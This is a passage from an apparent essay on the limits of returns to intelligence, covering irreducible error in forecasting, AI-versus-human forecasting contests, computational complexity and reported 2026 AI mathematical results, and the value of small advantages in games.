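average squared error = average of (*f*(*X*) − *m*(*X*))² + average variance of *Y* given *X*

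The first part depends on how far the forecast is from the best one possible with those facts, and better reasoning can reduce it to zero. The second part, called the irreducible error, depends on how much the outcome varies among cases that look identical to the forecaster. More intelligence can't reduce it without more facts.

Better data can make outcomes more predictable. Suppose that differences in teenagers' grades have three independent sources. Things recorded in a survey account for 20 per cent of the variation, things the survey could have recorded but did not, such as help from a neighbour, account for 50 per cent, and events after the survey account for 30 per cent. Even a perfect reasoner with this survey could explain only 20 per cent of the variation, but a better survey would raise the limit to 70 per cent. A given set of data therefore limits how much intelligence can improve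 a forecast, though a more intelligent forecaster might raise that limit by thinking of better things to measure.

The Brier score is a common measure of error for forecasts of events that either happen or don't. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If the facts support a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 on average, 60 per cent scores 0.22, and the ideal 70 per cent scores 0.21. The first ten points of improvement lower the score by 0.03 and the next ten by only 0.01. By this measure, returns to better judgement shrink as a forecaster approaches the limit.

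### How little the best models explained about children's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict individual life outcomes from a detailed survey. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge. The organizers gave researchers data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables about each, collected between a child's birth and age 9. Researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced. They could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organizers judged the final models on families whose outcomes the researchers had not seen.

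The organizers scored each model by comparing its squared error with the squared error from predicting the average for every family. A score (*R*²) of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Although 160 teams submitted predictions, the best scores were only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11 per cent smaller than the error from predicting the average, and 0.05 means it is about 2.5 per cent smaller.

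A simple statistical model with four predictors performed almost as well as the best entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, along with an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related. The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families.

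That pattern suggests the data limited the predictions more than the teams' skill did. But 4,242 families is a small sample for learning how thousands of variables relate to life outcomes, so the best possible use of those variables could still predict much better than any team did. To find out what the models missed, Ian Lundberg, Rachel Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They separate irreducible error from learning error, which comes from having too few examples or a model that cannot capture the true pattern. Irreducible error arose because some important events happened after the last survey, and because the surveys left out other influences or measured them crudely.

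The interviews are good evidence that each of these problems occurs, but 40 families are too few to show how much of the total error each one causes. A much larger sample would help, because learning error, unlike irreducible error, shrinks as the number of families grows.

### Two claims that people are already near the limit

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as capability per unit of input, conjectured in March 2026 that it has an upper bound. In posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because further improvements hardly matter once a ball is nearly round. He accepts that even smart individuals have not quite reached the bound. He says machines would also have greater speed, more working memory and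 perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools.

Smith, who expects large gains from AI even if Chollet is right, suggests a reason for such a bound. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even a mind with infinite computing power can extract only the information that is there. This is the same limit as irreducible error, and how much a better mind could gain depends on how close people already are to it. If people extract 90 per cent of the useful information in their data, a better mind could extract at most about 11 per cent more, but if they extract 1 per cent, it could extract up to a hundred times as much. Nobody has measured the share that people extract, so Chollet's conjecture remains a guess about how close they are to the limit.

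Towell objects in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that there can be no single best way to learn. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others, so human minds could be close to ideal for our ancestors' problems and far from ideal for different ones. But the theorem averages over every possible problem, including ones with no pattern to find, so a method could still be better than people at all the problems that actually come up. Still, the bound depends on the kind of problem, and being near it for one kind is little evidence about the others.

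Towell also doubts that tools can make up for a small working memory. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook but can still think about only a few at a time, so they may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from the interactions of many parts at once.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI could outperform people in few real-world mental tasks by as much as it does in chess, where speed matters a great deal. In many other tasks, they think irreducible error is high and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such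 as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people can mistake the limit of human accuracy for the limit of possible accuracy. In protein structure prediction, human accuracy had stalled at about 40 per cent before AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent, so a long plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a ceiling. The example is less relevant to elections, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, whereas an election can turn on a scandal that has not happened yet.

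### Contests between AI and human forecasters

Forecasting contests can directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs one called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of ten AI bots. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, on everything from elections and wars to business and sport. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, hid the professionals' forecasts from them, and combined each team's forecasts into one per question.

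The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average for each season:

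| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were clearly ahead in three of the first four seasons, and the bots did not improve steadily. Within the next year the gap almost vanished. The best individual professionals still have an edge. Four of them beat every bot in the summer of 2026, down from nine of the ten in the spring. Bots also still vary a lot in forecasting skill. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

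Results are similar on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often require judgement about one-off events.

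But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline did not change. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute makes the same point about its own results and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. FutureEval avoids this problem because people and bots answer the same new questions.

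In 2026, an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In August, shortly before the contest ended, AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

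The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, because a forecaster can gain an advantage by answering more questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. But it also came 37th of the 51 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone above it was in that group. A bot can keep answering questions without getting tired, which is useful, but it means that a high rank may partly reflect persistence rather than accuracy.

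Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but narrowly. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. The best bot in the summer FutureEval contest outscored six of the ten professionals, but the questions were not all geopolitical, and no AI system has a clear lead over the best human teams.

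### A shared ceiling or two crossing curves

If people and AI systems have both reached the limit set by the available information, their scores should be equal and stay equal. Their scores should also be equal for a while if AI is still improving and happens to be passing people now, so we can't tell from a single tie whether they have reached the limit.

The FutureEval scores are too noisy to settle the question. Wilson gives a *p*-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The results are compatible with a moderate lead for either side. If scores varied as much as they did in the spring contest, it would take nearly 19,000 questions to show reliably that a 0.26-point lead was real. The small change between spring and summer could mean that AI progress has reached a ceiling, but it could easily be chance.

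Comparing the teams' forecasts question by question would reveal more. Two forecasters who make perfect use of the same facts should give the same probability. If they give different probabilities, *a* and *b*, the Brier score of their average forecast is better than the average of their scores by (*a* − *b*)²/4. For example, if one gives an event a 60 per cent chance and the other 80 per cent, the gain is 0.01. If two teams score equally well but disagree, at least one must be missing something that the other has noticed, and the average of their forecasts will score better than either.

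The spring results suggest that the teams disagreed. The professionals scored better on 64 per cent of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the totals were almost even. Neither team can have made perfect use of all the information the two had between them. It is unclear how much the forecasts could improve, because the gain from averaging is only a minimum and a better method might achieve much more.

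Other errors are too regular to be noise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had been among the most pessimistic. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in November. One such surprise is weak evidence of bias, and faster progress than expected can make many related forecasts wrong at once. But forecasters who err in the same direction every year could improve by adjusting for it, so at least part of this error is reducible.

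AI is also further from the limit on conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime, than on ordinary ones. Conditional forecasts matter most for choosing what to do. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and that experts thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters in November 2026. If people are still ahead on these questions, AI cannot have reached the limit.

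Measuring the ceiling on forecasting accuracy directly would require running history many times from the same starting point, which is possible in a game. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilization, to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens. If they replayed the same position hundreds of times without changing anything, the variation in results would be the irreducible error for someone who knew the whole position. They could then measure how far people and AI systems were from the best possible score. The room for improvement may be different in the real world, but the experiment would at least show whether people and AI systems with equal scores tend to have both reached the limit.

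In the real world, the best test is to keep running contests between people and AI systems, with new questions, as the systems improve. If AI moves ahead, people were not at the limit, but if much more capable systems keep tying with people over thousands of questions, a shared limit becomes more likely. The people need to compete without help from those systems, because otherwise the two sides could stay tied even as AI improves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for comparing AI with "human + AI", which credits people with any improvement in AI.

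### Small gains in accuracy and large payoffs

Even if forecasts are close to the limit, a slightly better one can be worth a great deal. Consider a bettor who can double or lose any stake at even odds and is right with probability *p*. If the bettor stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth each time, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

*g* = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1, so someone who is right 52 per cent of the time should stake 4 per cent. Growth at that stake is about 2(*p* − ½)² per bet. Here are the typical results over 1,000 bets, alongside the bettor's average Brier score:

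| How often the bettor is right | Brier score | Wealth after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 1 × the start |
| 51% | 0.2499 | 1.2 × |
| 52% | 0.2496 | 2.2 × |
| 53% | 0.2491 | 6.1 × |
| 55% | 0.2475 | 150 × |

These bettors' Brier scores would be almost indistinguishable on a graph, but their wealth differs enormously because small advantages compound. Growth per bet also rises with the square of the advantage, so going from 51 to 52 per cent adds three times as much growth as going from 50 to 51. These are typical results, and luck still matters. After 1,000 bets, the bettor who is right 51 per cent of the time has almost a 40 per cent chance of having lost money.

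The same reasoning applies to the FutureEval scores. A forecaster who could bet at the odds implied by a rival's forecasts would, with the best stakes, multiply their wealth on each question by the probability they gave the true outcome divided by the probability the rival gave it. A real lead of 0.26 points per question, far too small for the contest to detect, would add only about 0.26 per cent each time but would multiply wealth about thirteenfold over 1,000 questions.

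Some people have reportedly made such profits. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a forecasting company founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. A system that was right 55 per cent of the time would need about 2,200 bets at even odds to do this. Alexander believes the claim, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them.

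Evidence from ForecastBench makes large profits look harder to earn. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, so they would have done better to copy it. None demonstrably beat it. Some of the other 85 may have had a small advantage, since small advantages are hard to detect, as in FutureEval. But the result suggests that prices already reflect most of what these forecasters know.

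Profit from betting depends on being more accurate than the price, so it is a relative return. It also shrinks as the bettor gets richer, because large bets move the price and there may be nobody willing to take the other side. If every trader used an equally good AI system, the price would reflect the systems' information and no trader would have an advantage. People who used the price to plan would still benefit from its greater accuracy, but the benefit could be small if prices were already nearly as accurate as possible.

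## Problems too large to compute, and what extra thinking buys

The amount of computation a problem requires is a limit on what intelligence can achieve, separate from chaos and missing information. A chess player can see the whole position and knows every rule, yet no person or machine plays perfectly because there are far too many possible continuations to examine.

### How running time grows

An algorithm's running time is the number of basic steps it takes, which usually depends on the size *n* of the problem. Here is the largest problem that a computer could finish in 10¹⁸ steps, about a second's work for a leading supercomputer, and in a thousand times as many:

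| Steps needed | Largest *n* with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest *n* with 10²¹ steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | 1,000 times |
| *n*² | 1 billion | 32 billion | 32 times |
| *n*³ | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times |
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 69 | 10 more |
| *n*! (the number of ways to order *n* things) | 19 | 21 | 2 more |

If the running time for a problem of size *n* is a fixed power of *n*, a thousandfold increase in computing multiplies the largest *n* the computer can handle. If the running time is 2ⁿ, the same increase adds only about ten to *n*, because each extra unit of *n* doubles the work and a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings.

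A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of *n*, the length of the input. It is in NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check within such a limit. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it has only 44,850 pairs of people. But among three billion users, the number of possible groups has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

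Fortnow's problem is NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of others, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class.

P versus NP was still unsolved on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had left it as the biggest open question in mathematics. Most researchers think P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), William Gasarch gives two of the usual reasons: many people have looked for a fast algorithm without success, and finding one would make every problem in NP easy at once. Gasarch finds the second more compelling but counts neither as a proof. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". But Scott Aaronson, another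 complexity theorist, writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) of feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

### The argument from intractable problems

Some critics of predictions about very powerful AI rely on these growth rates. The writer Ramez Naam argues that real-world problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, argues that people will never run out of work because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers. Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, spells out the steps such an argument needs: most tasks an intelligent agent faces are intractable, so anyone can solve only small cases; the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals; its rewards are only slightly greater; and over time those rewards make little difference.

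Planning illustrates the critics' point well. An agent that can choose among ten actions at each step has 10ᵈ possible plans of *d* steps. If it must examine every plan, a thousand times more computing lets it plan three steps further ahead. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so the same increase deepens an exhaustive search by fewer than two half-moves.

The argument would also hold if P = NP. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without assuming that P ≠ NP, that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes exponential time.

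Exponential growth would also limit a civilization with far more energy than ours. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A civilization that captured all of the Sun's light and used this minimum for each step could perform about 4 × 10⁵⁴ steps a year, enough to solve a 2ⁿ problem with *n* = 181. With a hundred billion such stars, it could reach *n* = 218. A computer that erased less information could solve larger problems, but each extra unit of *n* would still double the number of steps.

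The return to computing on an intractable problem is therefore logarithmic. As with precision in forecasting, the return to intelligence need not be logarithmic, because a more intelligent agent may find a method that needs far fewer steps. Branwen objects to nearly every part of the critics' argument. He adds that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of what AI does well, are hard in the same way that is supposed to stop AI.

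### Typical cases and the worst case

A problem can be NP-complete even if most of the cases people care about are easy. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a few very hard inputs are enough.

The best evidence for Branwen's reply comes from Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "*a* is true or *b* is false or *c* is true". With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Instead of trying them all, most modern solvers guess a value for one variable, work out what must follow, and continue until they find a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, they work out which combination of guesses caused it and add a clause that forbids that combination. One added clause can rule out an enormous number of assignments.

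Planning problems can be turned into SAT problems, and Branwen quotes results that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012. One satellite scheduling problem became a formula with 19.89 million variables and 70 million clauses. The number of possible assignments has about six million digits, so exhaustive search could not have solved even a tiny fraction of the problem. The planner found a solution in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single guess. Rintanen calls this an extreme case, and it comes from a standard set of benchmarks. Travelling salesman solvers have also found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points.

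These problems are manageable because they have structure. Each satellite's schedule depends little on most of the others, and a good tour seldom jumps between distant cities. The same kind of solver can struggle with a random formula of well under a thousand variables, which lacks such structure. Cryptographic codes are designed to be hard to break, and Fortnow asks in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) what people still need P = NP for besides breaking them.

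So worst-case hardness is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent can do in practice. But greater intelligence can also add little on easy cases. Once a solver has found the shortest tour of 85,900 points, nobody can find a shorter one. Greater intelligence helps most on problems whose structure existing solvers don't exploit, and nobody knows how common those are.

### Approximate answers

An agent can also settle for a nearly optimal answer. Branwen cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that, by 2007, was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. An excess of that proportion would add less than 5 kilometres to a 10,000-kilometre delivery route.

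This is a strong reply to the claim that intractable problems stop an agent from getting good results. It is weaker evidence that more intelligence brings high returns, because a perfect planner could shorten the world tour by at most 0.0474 per cent. Branwen answers that a logistics company with thin profit margins could gain a major advantage over its rivals by removing the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste. That is plausible, but the gain is largely relative to those rivals.

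For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. One example is splitting the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The best fast method guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many such problems, guaranteeing even slightly more than a standard method does is NP-hard. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the release also contained direct proofs of NP-hardness for this network problem and many related ones. Unless P = NP, no amount of intelligence will produce a fast method with a better guarantee. But the guarantee is for the worst case, and on an ordinary network a good program may get much closer to the maximum.

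### Faster machines and more of them

Complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as how long each step takes, so a person and a machine may face the same growth rate even if one is far quicker. Branwen argues that better code and specialized hardware could let an AI handle problems several times larger, and that an intelligent agent could acquire thousands or millions of times more computing power.

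How much a faster computer helps depends on how quickly the running time grows with the size of the problem, *n*. If the running time is *n*³, a machine that is a million times faster can solve problems 100 times larger. If it is 2ⁿ, the same machine adds only about 20 to *n*, and doubling *n* from 60 to 120 would take about 10¹⁸ times more computing. For problems that really need 2ⁿ steps, Branwen's replies about speed and resources are weak, and the critics are right that brute force soon stops being worthwhile.

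Yet even a logarithmic return can leave a wide gap between a person and a machine. If a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, a person who performed one step a second could finish one of size 24 in a year. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second could finish one of size 84 in the same time. The machine is a billion billion times faster but can handle a problem only three and a half times as large. Still, any task that required solving a problem of size 50 would be routine for the machine and impossible for the person.

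### Changing the problem

Often the most useful step is to replace a hard problem with an easier one that achieves the same goal. Branwen gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates poorly. Its owners can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its location. Similarly, a self-driving car can use laser sensors to make up for weaker vision.

Encryption is a more striking case because cryptographers choose problems they believe to be intractable. According to documents Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency often avoided those problems by stealing keys, planting bugs in hardware and tapping cables that carried unencrypted data. The difficulty of the mathematics often mattered little to whether a message stayed secret.

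This is Branwen's best reply, because finding an easier route to a goal is itself a large part of intelligence. It also undermines any attempt to infer an agent's power from the difficulty of one fixed problem. However, people have already thought of all these examples. They are good evidence that human intelligence can get around intractable problems, but they don't show how many more routes a superhuman mind would find.

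### Finding better methods

Some problems seem to need exponential time only because nobody has yet found a faster method. In 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds studied how to pair up as many points in a network as possible, where only linked points can form a pair. The number of possible pairings grows exponentially, but Edmonds found an algorithm whose running time does not. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) recounts that Edmonds had no accepted word for this kind of efficiency and suggested calling the algorithm "good".

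A better method can help far more than a faster machine, even when the time remains exponential. Suppose someone has to choose which of *n* numbers add up to a given total. Trying every selection takes 2ⁿ steps. A faster way is to split the numbers into two halves, list the possible sums of each, and look for a pair of sums, one from each half, that gives the right total. This takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. With 10¹⁸ steps, it raises the largest solvable *n* from 59 to 119. Reaching 119 by trying every selection would take nearly a billion billion times as much computing.

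In October 2026, AI systems found a better method for 3-SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem. It is the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three variables. The exponential time hypothesis, which researchers proposed in 1999 and used to derive many other results, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both proved it false. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model found the core of the method with no human input while writing 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels.

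Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

The O allows for an unknown constant factor in the exponent. As *n* grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of *n*, but extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still 0.97*n*. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that already has an exponent of about 0.69*n*. Under the same assumptions, the new formula gives a smaller exponent only for problems with more than about 10²⁶ variables. Fortnow expects that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the best solvers in practice.

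The discovery therefore greatly improved understanding but has so far not made computation faster. It also didn't help with the travelling salesman problem, for which the best algorithms still take about 2ⁿ steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. The critics' arithmetic still holds there, at least for exact answers to the hardest cases, but progress on 3-SAT is a good reason not to assume 2ⁿ is permanent unless someone has proved it.

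### Reaching a proven ceiling

To know whether more intelligence could still improve a method, researchers need a lower bound, a proof that every possible method takes at least a certain number of steps. In November 2026, OpenAI proved lower bounds that match the best possible methods for two of the most important calculations in computing.

Matrix multiplication combines two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The standard method takes about *n*³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to divide each table into four blocks and multiply the tables with seven block products instead of eight. Applying the same method repeatedly to smaller blocks reduces the total to about *n*^2.81. Later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and OpenAI's method of October 2026 lowered it to 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm with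 the same exponent.

Here is what those exponents imply for tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors:

| Method | Exponent | Operations | Gain over the previous method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 1,000 billion | |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion | 6 times |
| Best before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | 3 billion | 56 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion | 3 times |

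On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be lower than 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof. If a faster algorithm existed, it could be used to repeatedly compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually become smaller than another proof allows, so the faster algorithm cannot exist.

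The result also means that any method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for tables with *n* rows. For 10,000 rows, that is 500 million. The standard method uses a trillion multiplications, so no method could reduce the count by more than a factor of 2,000. Practical methods may fall well short of that saving. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous, which makes it useless for any table that a real computer could store.

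The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, is a clearer case of diminishing returns. For *N* = 1 million samples, direct calculation takes about 10¹² operations. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about *N* log *N*, or 20 million, which is 50,000 times fewer. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a new method that takes about *N*√(log *N*). If the constant factors were the same, that would be about 4.5 million operations, at best a further four- or fivefold reduction. OpenAI also proved that no method can do much better in the standard model, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two numbers.

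The bound applies only to the number of operations. On a real computer, moving data in and out of memory takes most of the time, so engineers may still find useful ways to reduce that time.

For other problems, the best known methods are still far from the ceiling. Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, compares two ways of combining the entries of a table. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a larger table, the permanent adds up every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them, which makes it far easier to compute. A table with 20 rows has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, yet a standard shortcut finds the determinant with about 2,700 multiplications.

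In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports Anthropic's lower bound as 2^Ω((log *n*)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, where Ω hides an unknown constant factor in the exponent. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. But if the constant is 1, the bound for *n* = 1,000 is only about 3 million operations, while the best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Better methods could exist almost anywhere between those two figures.

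The proof does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary computer programs may be much more powerful than calculations that only add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, treats it as mild evidence that P ≠ NP. Aaronson's confidence in that claim had fallen from 97 to 95 per cent after the exponential time hypothesis failed, and the proof raised it to 96.

Experts had misjudged limits in both directions. Many had expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, which was too optimistic, while those who believed the exponential time hypothesis were too pessimistic about 3-SAT. A long period without progress was weak evidence of a ceiling, as it was for protein structure prediction. A matching lower bound is much stronger evidence, but it applies only to the exact problem and kind of calculation the proof covers.

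### Small advantages in repeated contests

Branwen also replies that solving slightly larger problems can bring much larger rewards, especially in competition. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a chess player who chooses slightly better moves throughout a game can be almost certain to win.

If player A has an Elo rating of *R*ₐ and player B has a rating of *R*ᵦ, A's expected score per game is

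*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The 476-point difference gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Branwen treats this as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, which would give Komodo a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. Some of the 0.94 would come from draws, so Komodo would win fewer than 94 per cent of its games, but it would also lose fewer than 6 per cent.

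Longer contests can magnify much smaller advantages. If one side has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, its lead is only 35 Elo points. In a best-of-101 match it has to win at least 51 rounds. If the rounds are independent and none is a draw, the chance of that is

*P* = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45^(101−*k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101, which is about 0.84

C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* rounds the side wins. Other advantages give these results:

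| Chance of winning each round | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 58% |
| 52% | 66% |
| 55% | 84% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 65% | 99.9% |

The first five percentage points add 34 points to the chance of winning the match, the next five add 14, and the five after that add 2. Repetition therefore makes a small advantage valuable, but enlarging that advantage adds less and less. If a single early loss can end the contest, however, a side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round cannot rely on later rounds to make up for bad luck.

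### What extra search buys in chess and Hex

Researchers can directly measure the return to extra computing in games by giving one copy of a program more computing than another. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, did this with versions that looked different distances ahead. The first extra half-move of search added more than 300 Elo points, while the last one tested added about 120.

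Chess programmers have long used a rule of thumb that each doubling of search time adds 50 to 70 rating points. At 60 points, each doubling multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(60/400), or 1.41, so the odds grow roughly with the square root of the computing. A thousand times more computing may let a program see only a few moves further ahead, but it raises its odds of beating the original version to about 32 to 1. The critics' argument fails because a slightly deeper search can bring a much greater reward. The computer scientist Edward Felten has drawn a different lesson from chess ratings, about how fast machines could improve the design of machines.

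Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw, so the gains probably cannot continue for ever. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero play itself. About 88 per cent of games were drawn when it had one second per move, and about 98 per cent when it had a minute. If a better program still drew 98 per cent of its games against an opponent at this level and won the rest, it would score 51 per cent, a lead of only 7 Elo points, however much more computing it used. Organizers of computer chess championships now start games from unbalanced positions so that fewer end in draws.

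People are still far from that ceiling, so a machine can gain very little from extra search against another top machine and still have an overwhelming advantage over every human.

Hex is a game without draws in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, which can be any size. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs similar to AlphaZero with different amounts of computing, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On each board, strength barely rose at first, then climbed by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing, and levelled off at perfect play. Jones compared the climb to a contest in which each player draws one random number for each unit of computing it has, and the highest number wins. In that contest, a player with twice as much computing as its opponent would win two-thirds of the time.

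Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven, so ten times more computing extended perfect play by only about one board size. But while neither player was close to perfect, the same increase was enough to win about 95 per cent of games. The experiment measured both the critics' limit and Branwen's reply in the same game. The small boards and modest programs make this a historical result, and other games could have different numbers.

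## When experiments, time and institutions are the bottleneck

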